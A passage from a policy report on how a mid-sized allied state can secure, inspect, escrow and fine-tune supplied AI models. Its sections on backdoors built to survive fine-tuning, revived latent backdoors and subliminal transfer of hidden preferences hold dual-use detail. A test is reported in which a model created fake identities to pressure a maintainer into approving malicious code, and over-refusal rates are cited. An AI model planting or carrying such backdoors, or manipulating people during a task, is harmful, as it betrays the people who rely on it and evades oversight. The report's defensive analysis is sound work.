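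An agency under the president would still be poorly placed to find a model's hidden loyalty to the president. The Foundation for American Innovation therefore wants Congress to put the evaluator outside the executive branch, perhaps in the Government Accountability Office, the auditor that examined the F-35. The evaluator would test government models and the commercial ones that officials use, report to Congress, and publish what it could. The foundation also points out that the access officials need to check a model for hidden loyalties could help someone influence its behaviour. The Commerce Department is an example of concentrated power, since it houses the American testing institute and issued the June order.

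This arrangement would protect Americans better than allies. The evaluator would check that a model was loyal to American law and the Constitution above any official. Allies would also benefit if the evaluator found a secret loyalty to the White House. But a model that served the lawful interests of the United States while harming an ally might pass, and Congress would have little reason to object.

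ECFR's proposal goes furthest, calling for an independent multinational authority to certify, manage and distribute shared military software. It is based on the example of Linux, an operating system with public code that many companies adapt while a central foundation maintains the core. ECFR was writing about command systems and drone software such as the Government Reference Architecture, and its plan requires every participating government to be able to see the source code. That would be hard to copy for AI models, because the weights of a leading American model are among its maker's most valuable secrets. If Washington refuses, ECFR wants the EU to build its own architecture with Britain, Canada, Norway and Ukraine, which would be expensive. To do the same for AI, they would need a competitive model as well as somewhere to test it.

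Of these bodies, only a multinational authority could credibly investigate the supplier state, but the supplier state has the least reason to accept it. Mutual recognition is more attainable. Allies could start with it, send their own staff to work in the American agency, and keep private tests at home for questions the agency is reluctant to investigate. The F-35 laboratories in Florida operate under a similar compromise.

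### The supplier's objections

Suppliers would object that each additional reviewer could leak their secrets. Anthropic says some of what its evaluators see would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as information about training and computing. Huawei accepted a similar risk once it had a building and vetted staff that it trusted, and Anthropic has now accepted it for METR. An ally also does not need to know everything METR saw. The pace of Anthropic's research, for example, has little bearing on whether a sorting model has a backdoor. The training data is relevant, but it is among the things suppliers most want to protect, so the evaluator would have to search it on the supplier's machines and take away only the results.

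Tests can also cause trouble for outsiders. Bot Mutiny reports that during a test by Britain's institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations found no evidence of real-world harm, but a supplier would reasonably want to know in advance who would be responsible for such an accident. The simplest precaution is to test a model on an isolated network unless the test needs the internet.

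A supplier might fear the consequences of an honest result even more. In June, one jailbreak led to a worldwide shutdown within a day or so. If every serious finding were reported directly to the US government, a company might cooperate as little as possible, and allies might hesitate to report a fault in a model they depended on. The agreement should therefore specify how the evaluator will confirm a finding and how long the supplier has to fix it before a government acts, with an exception for immediate danger.

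Some companies may decide that a joint evaluator is in their interest. The Foundation for American Innovation suggests that a company whose models are regularly checked by outsiders can truthfully tell an official who wants a backdoor that somebody would find it. Current tests are less reliable than this implies, but even a moderate chance of discovery might deter a company or an official. A single joint evaluation would also be less work for the company than a separate one for each ally. And ten allies who buy together have more influence than one, though no AI company depends on these allies as much as Huawei depended on access to British networks.

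American export law could block joint evaluation even if the companies agreed to it. The June order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, so allied engineers at a joint evaluator in Washington would have lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else. They could not have checked whether the jailbreak was as dangerous as officials believed or whether the new filter fixed it. To keep access, they would need a standing licence that an emergency order did not automatically suspend.

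## What would placing a model in escrow secure?

Allies can lose access to a model overnight, as they did in June 2026, even if they have tested it thoroughly together. Escrow might prevent this by having the supplier deposit a copy of the model with a third party, which would have to release it to the ally if specified events occurred. Companies have long used escrow to protect themselves against losing ordinary software. No AI company seems to have a public contract that puts the weights of a leading model in escrow for another government.

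### How software escrow works

EscrowTech, which sells escrow services, describes an arrangement between three parties. A vendor deposits material that a customer depends on, and a neutral agent holds the deposit and manages any release. Their contract sets out what the vendor deposits, how often the vendor updates it, and when the agent must hand it over.

The simplest contracts protect a customer only if the vendor goes bankrupt. techUK's *Our contracts and service* offers one of these, and another in which the two sides negotiate further events that allow a release. According to Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow*, common events include a failure to maintain the system and a change of owner that affects support. The customer asks for a release, the agent tells the vendor, and the vendor has a set period to object. A bankruptcy contract would not have helped Britain with its Chinooks, because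 Boeing stayed in business and the ministry needed to examine the code while Boeing was still its supplier.

A deposit is useful only if somebody can turn it into working software. Codekeeper sells three levels of checking. The first is a monthly automated check that the agreed files are present and current. The second builds the software from the deposit. In the third and most thorough, specialists in an isolated room rebuild the software from the deposit alone and run the tasks the customer cares about.

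Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for how often escrow deposits are usable. Escode's *Why Software Escrow Needs More Than Just Storage* (2025) warns that untested deposits may be incomplete or out of date, though Escode sells such tests. SCL's *Investing in business continuity*, an article for technology lawyers, attributes failures to unsuitable terms and to parties who don't carry out or manage the agreement. Regular checks are at least practical. ICANN's *Registrar Data Escrow Deposit Verification and Error Reporting* (2022) sets out standard codes for reporting faults in the data that sellers of domain names must deposit.

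Defence examples are hard to find. Under British guidance on buying from abroad, *DSPCR chapter 13 security of supply*, officials should weigh industrial, technological, legal and political factors, and may sometimes conclude that a foreign supplier is the best choice. An escrow contract would have to cover the risks arising from those factors.

### The nearest precedents

In April 2025 Microsoft promised to store back-up copies of its code in a secure repository in Switzerland. If a court made the company suspend its services in Europe, European partners would have the legal right to use the code to keep those services running. Microsoft also promised to challenge any government order to suspend its European cloud. *One year on* (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, 2026) reports that this second promise is now in Microsoft's contracts with European governments. It also describes a partnership with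 the German provider Delos Cloud for keeping services going in a crisis, but it does not mention the Swiss copies, so it is unclear whether those exist yet. The promise to store code did not mention AI weights.

Amazon's cloud company, AWS, has a different arrangement for its European cloud. Its *Built, operated, controlled, and secured in Europe* promises that authorised employees living in the EU will have independent access to a replica of the source code. The copy is for use in Europe, but the people with access to it work for Amazon. InfoQ (2026) quotes a sceptic who asked what would stop Amazon's head office or the US government from disabling the system remotely. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* concludes that such products often change how a country depends on American companies without ending that dependence.

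Some companies already sell "AI escrow" for material other than the model itself. Codekeeper's *AI escrow* stores the prompts and workflows a customer has built around a model, so that the customer can recover them if the provider disappears. The mid-sized state should keep copies of its own prompts and workflows anyway, but those copies would not give it a model to run.

Researchers have proposed parts of what an ally would need. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests an American-led partnership that could send weights to licensed organisations in each member state. This would be a direct transfer, with no event needed to trigger release. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which the weights stay encrypted until a third party approves their release or several parties do so jointly. It is meant to stop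 a company from deploying a dangerous model, but a similar lock could protect weights held in escrow for an ally.

### What the deposit would have to contain

For the sorting model, a usable deposit would include:

- the weights of the version the ally actually uses, with a fingerprint so that anyone can identify the file
- the software that runs the model, including the other programs it depends on
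- the safety filters and the supplier's standing instructions
- an installation guide, a list of known faults and past test results
- any keys or licences that the software checks when it starts

The last item is easy to overlook, but if the software has to contact the supplier's server before it will run, a perfect copy of everything else is useless after a cut-off. The guide matters too. Escode's *Your software escrow verification questions answered* points out that having the code is not the same as knowing how to build it, and that a deposit should include any special tools the developer used.

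The ally also needs computers to run the model, which an escrow agent cannot store for it. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) uses the example of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, its weights would take up 5.6 terabytes, which fits on one large hard disk, but its developer recommends running it on 64 or more AI chips working together. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the infrastructure to run capable models for government and critical services would cost a country tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

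The ally would have to buy the chips before any quarrel, because the United States also controls their export. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a November rule that requires licences to send advanced chips to five more countries, including Singapore and Brazil. None of the five is in NATO, but the list can grow. Until the ally needs the deposited model, it could use the chips for other work and switch to the model once or twice a year as a drill. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend regular tests like this for any fallback.

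### How quickly a deposit ages

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and had released Fable 5.1 and 5.2 by early December. If a supplier released a new version every three months but updated the escrow deposit once a year, the deposit would be three versions behind just before each update.

An old version held in escrow would still rank familiar reports as well as it did when the ally last used it. But it would lack later repairs, so a jailbreak discovered after the deposit would still work. Its training would also not cover newer weapons or military units, so analysts would have to describe them in its instructions.

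An open-weight model could overtake an old model held in escrow. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that Kimi K3 showed how quickly the gap with closed models can narrow, and an ally can download such a model without an escrow agent or an American licence. They recommend storing the weights domestically, since governments may restrict access to open models too. But Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models, and a NATO intelligence service may not want to trust a Chinese model with its reports. It would also have to test the new model from scratch, whereas its analysts would already know the faults of the one in escrow.

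The supplier should therefore update the deposit whenever the ally adopts a new version, rather than on a fixed date each year. Every update requires another transfer of weights that both sides have to protect, and another check that the deposit runs.

### Splitting the key

An ordinary escrow agent can usually open the deposit alone, so both sides have to trust the agent completely. Secret sharing, a standard method in cryptography, reduces the need for that trust. The supplier encrypts the deposit and splits the decryption key into, say, five shares, any three of which are enough to recover it. The supplier keeps two, the ally gets two, and a neutral holder gets one.

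A toy example shows how this works. Let the key be 12. The supplier picks two random numbers, say 5 and 2, and uses them to write the curve

*f*(*x*) = 12 + 5*x* + 2*x*².

The shares are the values of *f* at *x* = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 19, 30, 45, 64 and 87. The supplier keeps 19 and 30, the ally receives 45 and 64, and the neutral holder receives 87. Only one curve of this type passes through any three points, so three shares are enough to find *f*(0), which is the key. For the ally and the neutral holder, the calculation is

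10 × 45 − 15 × 64 + 6 × 87 = 12.

With only two points, every possible key has a different curve that passes through them. Real systems use enormous keys and do the arithmetic modulo a large prime number, so that two shares reveal nothing about the key. A dishonest supplier could hand out shares of the wrong key, but some versions of the method let each holder check their share without revealing it.

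Neither the supplier nor the ally can open the deposit with its own shares alone, but either can if the neutral holder adds its shares. Changing the number of shares needed changes who has power over a release.

| Shares needed | Who can open the deposit | Who can stop the ally from opening it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The supplier or the ally alone | Nobody |
| 3 | Any two of the three parties | No single party |
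| 4 | The supplier and the ally together | The supplier |
| 5 | All three together | The supplier or the neutral holder |

A supplier might propose requiring four shares to open the deposit, as extra protection against theft. But the ally and the neutral holder would have three shares between them, so an ally whose supplier had cut it off would need that supplier's consent to open the deposit.

With a threshold of three, the neutral holder decides every dispute and is the obvious target for pressure. The parties could split the holder's share again among institutions in three countries, so that any two could recover it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a different use of escrow, in which the United States would deposit assets to back its promises about AI, and warns that a powerful United States might be able to steal them back. The United States would not need to steal its own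 company's weights, but it could try to erase the only copy an ally could reach, so the ally should keep several copies of the encrypted file.

### Releasing a model during a quarrel

An ally would want the model released whenever the supplier stopped providing it, whatever the reason. The contract should define the trigger as something the neutral holder can observe, such as 48 hours without service while the ally's payments are up to date, because the two sides will probably disagree about who is to blame. The release also needs to be fast. The US government gave Anthropic just 90 minutes in June, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). If the supplier had several weeks to object, the ally would be without its model for longer than the June shutdown lasted.

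The order that triggers the release may also forbid it, since access to the weights is probably a release of technology under export law, according to Harvard Law Review. No general American rule now requires a licence specifically for weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required one for the most advanced models, but the Commerce Department stopped enforcing it that May. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the rule was still legally in effect a year later, and *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the department has since repealed it. But the June letter showed that the department can impose a licence requirement on a named model in an afternoon. A company that received such a letter could not lawfully help with a release, so the escrow has to work without further action by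 the supplier.

Keeping the encrypted deposit on the ally's soil would help, and American law partly allows it. The Commerce Department regulation *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers* lets a company store unclassified technology or software abroad without this counting as an export. The encryption must meet certain standards, the country must not be under an American arms embargo, and the company must not give any third party the means of decryption. A deposit in the ally's capital would therefore probably not count as an export if the supplier kept the whole key, but the ally would then be unable to use it.

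Splitting the key makes the law harder to apply. The ally and the neutral holder would have enough shares to open the deposit, so officials could argue that the supplier had already given them the means of decryption. BIS's *§ 734.19 Transfer of access information* (2016) requires the same kind of permission for handing over a key as for handing over the software, if the company knows that handing over the key will lead to an unauthorised release. It would be safest to get a licence that covers both the deposit and a later release before any shares are distributed. The two governments would then negotiate while relations were good, and Washington could not block a release simply by leaving an application unanswered.

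The US government could still revoke the licence, although the shares would already be abroad. It could also threaten the neutral holder, since American export rules apply to many items even after they leave the country. A commercial escrow company with American customers would probably give in, but a public institution in a third country or an international body would be better able to refuse.

A treaty exemption would be harder to undo than a licence. The defence trade treaty that Britain wanted at the time of the F-35 dispute took effect in 2012 and allows approved British organisations to receive some American military technology without individual licences. An AI treaty could exempt escrow releases to named ministries from licensing and count notice of withdrawal as a release event. Woodward and Rogoyski want allies to seek related assurances, including published criteria for restrictions,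 advance consultation and exceptions for allies. Chavez suggests clearer terms for suspending service and a right to leave with a workable alternative.

As with a guarantee of supply, Washington would probably refuse an exemption that covered models it considered dangerous. It might accept one limited to versions that the ally had already used for six months without an American objection. Such an exemption would not have covered Fable 5, which was three days old in June, but it would protect the older models that a ministry is more likely to depend on. The ally would still have to trust the United States to honor the exemption. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, which draws on a workshop held five days after the June order, reports that many countries do not see the United States as a credible long-term partner. But a deposit already in the ally's capital depends less on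 American promises than a guarantee of future service does.

### Theft from the escrow

The supplier's main worry would still be theft of the weights. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), protecting weights against the most capable states could take many years. Encryption removes much of this risk while the deposit stays closed, because a thief would need both the file and three shares of the key. The weights are most exposed when somebody decrypts them for a drill, an inspection or a release. A release also cannot be undone, because the ally would still have the key after the dispute ends.

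The supplier could reduce the risk by releasing the model only into a sealed machine on the ally's premises, so that the ally could keep sorting reports but could not copy the weights. Someone with the machine and cheap equipment might still extract its keys, as the attacks on Intel and AMD processors showed, but an allied government would have much more to lose from doing so than an ordinary thief. The machine would have to start without the supplier's permission, or it would fail when the ally needed it.

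Storing everything in one building would create another risk, because a single attack could destroy it. CNAS (2026) argues that sovereignty should mean continuity in a crisis rather than control over a physical location. That argument suits American cloud companies, but it is a fair warning to a state within range of Russian missiles. The ally should keep a second copy of the encrypted deposit in another friendly country, with access to enough chips there to run it.

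### Inspection before any release

Escrow can also let a trusted party inspect the model long before the ally needs the copy. Microsoft offers similar access to ordinary software, letting qualified government authorities read its source code at secure centres, including one in Ireland. This helps a government look for flaws, but does not let it keep the software running after a cut-off.

The five shares could serve both purposes. The supplier and the neutral holder could open the deposit together for an inspection, without giving the ally the key. Engineers from a joint evaluator could then look for backdoors, confirm that the model runs from the deposit alone, and test it on the ally's old reports. Afterwards the supplier would encrypt the deposit with a new key and issue new shares, because anyone who had seen the old key could otherwise open the deposit.

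The supplier might agree to a deposit but refuse to let anyone inspect it, since each inspection exposes the weights. The ally would then have a copy that might not run or might contain a backdoor. The copy would still be worth having if the alternative was no model. The ally could test it on old reports within a day before relying on it.

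## What does an ally gain by fine-tuning the model itself?

A copy of the sorting model released from escrow would have the same faults as the hosted version it replaced. If it ranked reports of fishing boats near a seabed cable too low, the mid-sized state could try to correct this through sovereign fine-tuning, which means that a state trains a supplied model further on its own data and under its own control.

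The intelligence service can use its archive of old reports as training material. For each report, an analyst writes the priority and summary that the model should produce. The training program runs the report through the model, compares the model's answer with the analyst's, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the analyst's answer more likely. This is called supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the other common method, the model writes its own answers and the program rewards the better ones.

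### Training less than 1 per cent of the numbers

Adjusting every weight in a large model takes a great deal of memory, so many organisations train a low-rank adapter instead. A model's weights are mostly arranged in large tables, or matrices. A matrix *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries. The adapter leaves *W* alone and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, so the model uses

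*W* + *BA*.

If the adapter has rank 16, *B* has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each matrix has 65,536 entries, so the ally trains 131,072 numbers, or 0.8 per cent as many as *W* contains.

Given a list of 4,096 numbers *x*, this part of the model computes *Wx* + *B*(*Ax*). *A* condenses the list to 16 numbers, and *B* turns them into a correction for each of the 4,096 outputs. Training usually starts with *B* at zero, so the adapter changes nothing at first. The ally can store the adapter in a small file, remove it to get the original model back, or train separate adapters for its army and navy. But training the adapter does not change *W*, so anything hidden in the supplier's original weights remains there.

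### What the ally can teach the model

The mid-sized state could train the model on reports in its own language, with its army's abbreviations and place names. It could teach the model its doctrine and its law, for example with pairs of cases, one in which the brigade is allowed to ask for cluster shells and one in which it isn't. It could also train the model on secret reports that no supplier has seen. An adapter might memorise parts of those reports, so the state would have to keep the adapter secret too.

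Training on military subjects does not necessarily remove a supplier's restrictions. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested models on 221 questions that American veterans wrote. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b refused 97.0 per cent of them, and a version tuned for military work refused 96.7 per cent. The researchers work for the company that sells the tuned version, and the veterans chose questions that a model was likely to refuse, so everyday refusal rates should be much lower. Still, the comparison suggests that an ally has to train for the specific change it wants. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) found that some models refused valid questions about rules of engagement, apparently because of words such as "engage".

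How much the ally can change also depends on where it does the training. If it uses a supplier's tuning service, the supplier chooses the permitted methods, can reject examples that break its rules, and keeps the tuned model on its own machines. The F-35 laboratories in Florida similarly let allies control the data but not the core of the system. An ally with its own copy of the model can change any weight and repeat the training whenever it likes, but it needs the chips and engineers.

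Secret data is the main obstacle to using the supplier's service. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) recommends confidential computing, which lets a government fine-tune a model in an American company's cloud without exposing the data to that company. Confidential computing costs more than ordinary cloud computing and relies on the same American chips and certificates as attestation. It also doesn't keep the service running after an export order.

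### Backdoors that survive training

An ally can't rely on its own fine-tuning to remove a backdoor it inherited with the model. Its training examples almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so training never corrects the model's response to it. Fine-tuning weakens the backdoor only if changes made for other reasons happen to disrupt that response.

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary backdoors lost 50 to 70 per cent of their effectiveness over several rounds of fine-tuning. They then designed a backdoor to survive this process, choosing trigger words for which learning the backdoor and learning an ordinary task would change the model in similar ways. Later fine-tuning on the task therefore helped to preserve the backdoor, which kept more than 99 per cent of its effectiveness.

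*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment closer to an ally's situation. An attacker supplied a programming model that uploaded a file of passwords when the code contained a certain comment. The attacker knew what kind of work the buyer would train the model for but had no access to the buyer's data. The buyer then trained the model on clean tasks, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. Before this training, the ordinary backdoor worked every time. The table shows how often each kind of backdoor still worked afterwards in 100 tests.

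| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary backdoor, after supervised fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Backdoor built to last, after supervised fine-tuning | Backdoor built to last, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| 7 billion | 20 | 20 | 74 | 76 |
| 30 billion | 7 | 8 | 37 | 36 |

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the triggered behaviour, and reinforcement learning hardly changed the result. Even the remaining 7 or 8 per cent would be useful to an enemy who could send the trigger many times.

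Reinforcement learning can also revive a backdoor that seems to have gone. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, trained two models to send questions to an attacker's server, but so weakly that they did it at most 0.2 per cent of the time. Because the server returned correct answers, the models earned more reward during clean reinforcement learning when they used it, and they learned to use it more. The rate rose to 40–98 per cent on the kinds of question in the training data and 13–30 per cent on new kinds. When the researchers planted the behaviour even more weakly in one of the models, training did not revive it.

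This attack works only if the model can reach the attacker's server during training, so an ally can block it by training on a disconnected machine. An ally that trains through the supplier's service would have to ask whether the training environment had internet access and who checked where the model's requests went.

Another promising way to remove an unknown backdoor is to plant a second, harmless one with a known trigger, then train the model to ignore that trigger. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, ran 115 experiments on a model with 8 billion parameters. Planting the second backdoor erased the original about 56 per cent of the time, and training the model to ignore the known trigger removed almost all the rest. The original trigger no longer set off the malicious action, but traces of it remained in the model's internal activity.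 An ally with a full copy of the model should probably try this, though the original backdoors in these experiments were ordinary ones, and a backdoor built to last might be harder to remove.

### Preferences hidden in harmless data

The mid-sized state may not have enough reports in its own language to fine-tune on, and a supplier's model could quickly write thousands more. But training on another model's answers can pass on that model's preferences, even when the answers seem unrelated to those preferences, as in the Phantom Transfer experiment.

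Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. They told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on those lists, and the copy also came to prefer owls.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) explains how this can happen. The instruction to love owls shifts the model's internal activity in a particular direction, which leaves slight traces in the numbers the model writes. A copy of the model trained on those numbers learns roughly the same shift. The numbers usually don't have this effect on a different model, because it represents owls differently. In these experiments, subliminal learning occurred only when the researchers trained an adapter, which is the method an ally is most likely to use.

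Reading the examples would not reliably reveal the problem. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that preferences passed even through faithful paraphrases of unrelated text, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that the effect extends beyond text. An ally can reduce the risk by using a model from a different family to write its examples. It should be especially careful if it has removed an unwanted preference from its own copy of a model, since examples written by an uncleaned copy could put that preference back.

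Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, offer a way to look for such a preference without knowing what it is. The suspect model writes examples for several unrelated tasks, and the examiner trains a separate copy of the original model on each set. Each copy's weights change in many directions at once. A skill should change them by very different amounts from task to task, but a hidden preference should change them by about the same amount every time. For each direction, the examiner can calculate

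inconsistency = variance ÷ (average)².

Suppose that across three tasks the weights move by 2, 6 and 10 units in one direction and by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in another. The inconsistency is about 0.3 for the first direction and 0.007 for the second, so the second is the better candidate for a hidden preference, even though the weights move less in that direction. The examiner then exaggerates the change in the second direction and observes which topics begin to appear in the model's output.

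The method recovered the animal preferences that the researchers had planted and could suppress them with almost no loss of performance. But it always returns some direction, even if there is nothing to find.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also damage a sound model. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers about other subjects, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), it affected 20 per cent of answers to eight chosen questions and 6 per cent of answers to a set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course.

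This matters to armed forces because they have lawful reasons to train a model on malicious code or on plans to deceive an enemy. The security course result suggests that the training examples should make the legitimate purpose clear, though deception plans might not affect a model the way code does.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause misalignment. They scored each model from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result). Ministral-3-14B, from the French company Mistral, scored highest at 0.565, while Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.001. These scores are a poor basis for choosing between French and Chinese models, because part of Ministral's score may reflect a general loss of ability, and Qwen's unusual design may have limited what the fine-tuning adapter could change.

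Versions trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no harm. An ally whose analysts write and check the examples faces much less risk than one that trains on poisoned or badly labelled data.

### Testing again, and after every update

Any fine-tuning changes the model that the supplier or a joint evaluator tested, so the ally has to repeat the safety tests. It can run each test with and without the adapter to see what its own training changed.

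The tests should be broad. Domingues and colleagues found that training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions, averaged over eight models, but increased discriminatory answers. They also cite evidence that some remedies only hide the problem, leaving a model that passes standard tests but misbehaves in particular contexts. The ally should therefore include prompts that resemble its training examples.

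A supplier's update can undo this work, because the ally trained *BA* to correct the old *W*. Suppose the old model gives a cable report an urgency score of 2, and the adapter raises it to the correct score of 5. If the supplier improves the model so that it gives 5 without the adapter, the old adapter might raise the score to 8, above that of a missile launch. Real changes are less tidy, but the ally can't assume that the correction still fits. If the new version has matrices of a different size, the adapter won't work.

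The ally should therefore keep its examples, training settings and tests, so it can train and check a new adapter for each version. If suppliers release new versions every three months, a small team might decide to skip some. On a hosted service, the old version would have to stay available until the new adapter was ready, as it would for a joint evaluation.

### Starting from an open-weight model

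An ally could avoid much of this dependence by fine-tuning a downloaded open-weight model. Many governments already do something similar. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Some build on America's Llama, France's Mistral or China's Qwen, and others train a model from scratch.

The best open-weight models are a few months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a set of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. For sorting reports, a model that matches the closed models of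 six months ago may be good enough, particularly after training on the ally's own language.

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026), so an ally would need about as much hardware for it as for Kimi K3. None of the 16 notable open-weight releases examined in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the full recipe for its training data. But the report mentions a Swiss public consortium that released a model's weights, data and training code, which would give an ally much more to inspect.

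An adversary can download the same model and practise attacks on it for as long as it likes. The ally can keep its adapter secret, but most of the model would be identical to the adversary's copy.

### The objections to Chinese models

Security tests have given allies some reason for caution. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, reported that agents built on a DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks as agents built on leading American models. With a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. These results are evidence of weak safeguards, but they don't show that the model has a backdoor. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI exports, and the DeepSeek model it tested is now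 out of date.

Another result from 2025 looked more like a trigger. CrowdStrike, an American security company, found that DeepSeek R1 wrote code with serious flaws about 19 per cent of the time, but about 27 per cent when the request mentioned Tibet. CrowdStrike thought emergent misalignment was a plausible cause, since DeepSeek had trained the model to follow the Chinese government's political line. It did not conclude that anyone had planned the effect.

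A separate objection is that using Chinese open models makes an ally dependent on China. In October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on some AI technology. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing was making clear that it could cut off open models, not actually doing so. If it did, an ally would keep any weights it had already downloaded but might not get the next version. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that uncritical use of Chinese models would replace one dependency with another.

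An ally may also get a Chinese model without choosing one. Zhan and colleagues point out that Composer 2, a programming model from the American company Cursor, started from the weights of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. A ministry should therefore ask an American supplier which model its product started from.

### Should America export open weights?

CNAS wants Washington to include American open-weight models in its AI export programme. Foreign governments could adapt and examine them without relying on American servers, and would have less reason to choose cheaper Chinese ones. Washington would promote only models that had passed rigorous tests for dangerous capabilities, and companies would keep their most advanced models closed. A letter hosted by Microsoft (2026) similarly argues that America's leadership depends on a strong open ecosystem and not on one frontier model.

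The main argument against open release is that developers lose control of weights once they publish them (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). CNAS accepts that open release weakens both safeguards and commercial control, and that safeguards matter more as models become more capable, especially at cyberattacks. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes deciding how openly to release each model according to how safe its developer can show it to be.

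Instead of publishing the weights, the supplier could license a private copy to the ally, which could then do the same fine-tuning without Russia getting a copy too. Theft would still be a risk, but a smaller one than publication, which makes the weights available to everyone at once.

### European models

A European supplier would reduce an ally's exposure to American export orders. In January 2026 France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives its forces and several public bodies access to Mistral's models, which run on French infrastructure. France can adapt the models with its own data and has legal power over the company. The mid-sized state would not automatically have either advantage if it bought the same models. It would still depend on a foreign supplier and need the same contractual rights and tests as with an American one.

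ICDS gives another reason for European models. European governments had assumed that AI-enabled weapons from the United States would keep following principles the allies had agreed on, but American policy now puts more weight on speed and rejects regulatory constraints. ICDS wants European allies to build an entire AI ecosystem together. That would take years and a lot of money, and European developers still rely heavily on American chips.

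In the meantime, the mid-sized state could prepare a set of examples and tests that does not depend on any one supplier. An adapter fits only the model it was trained for, but the analysts' examples can be used to train an American, French or open-weight model. The state could start with a few thousand old reports and regularly try them on a second model, so it has a replacement ready if it loses access to the first.
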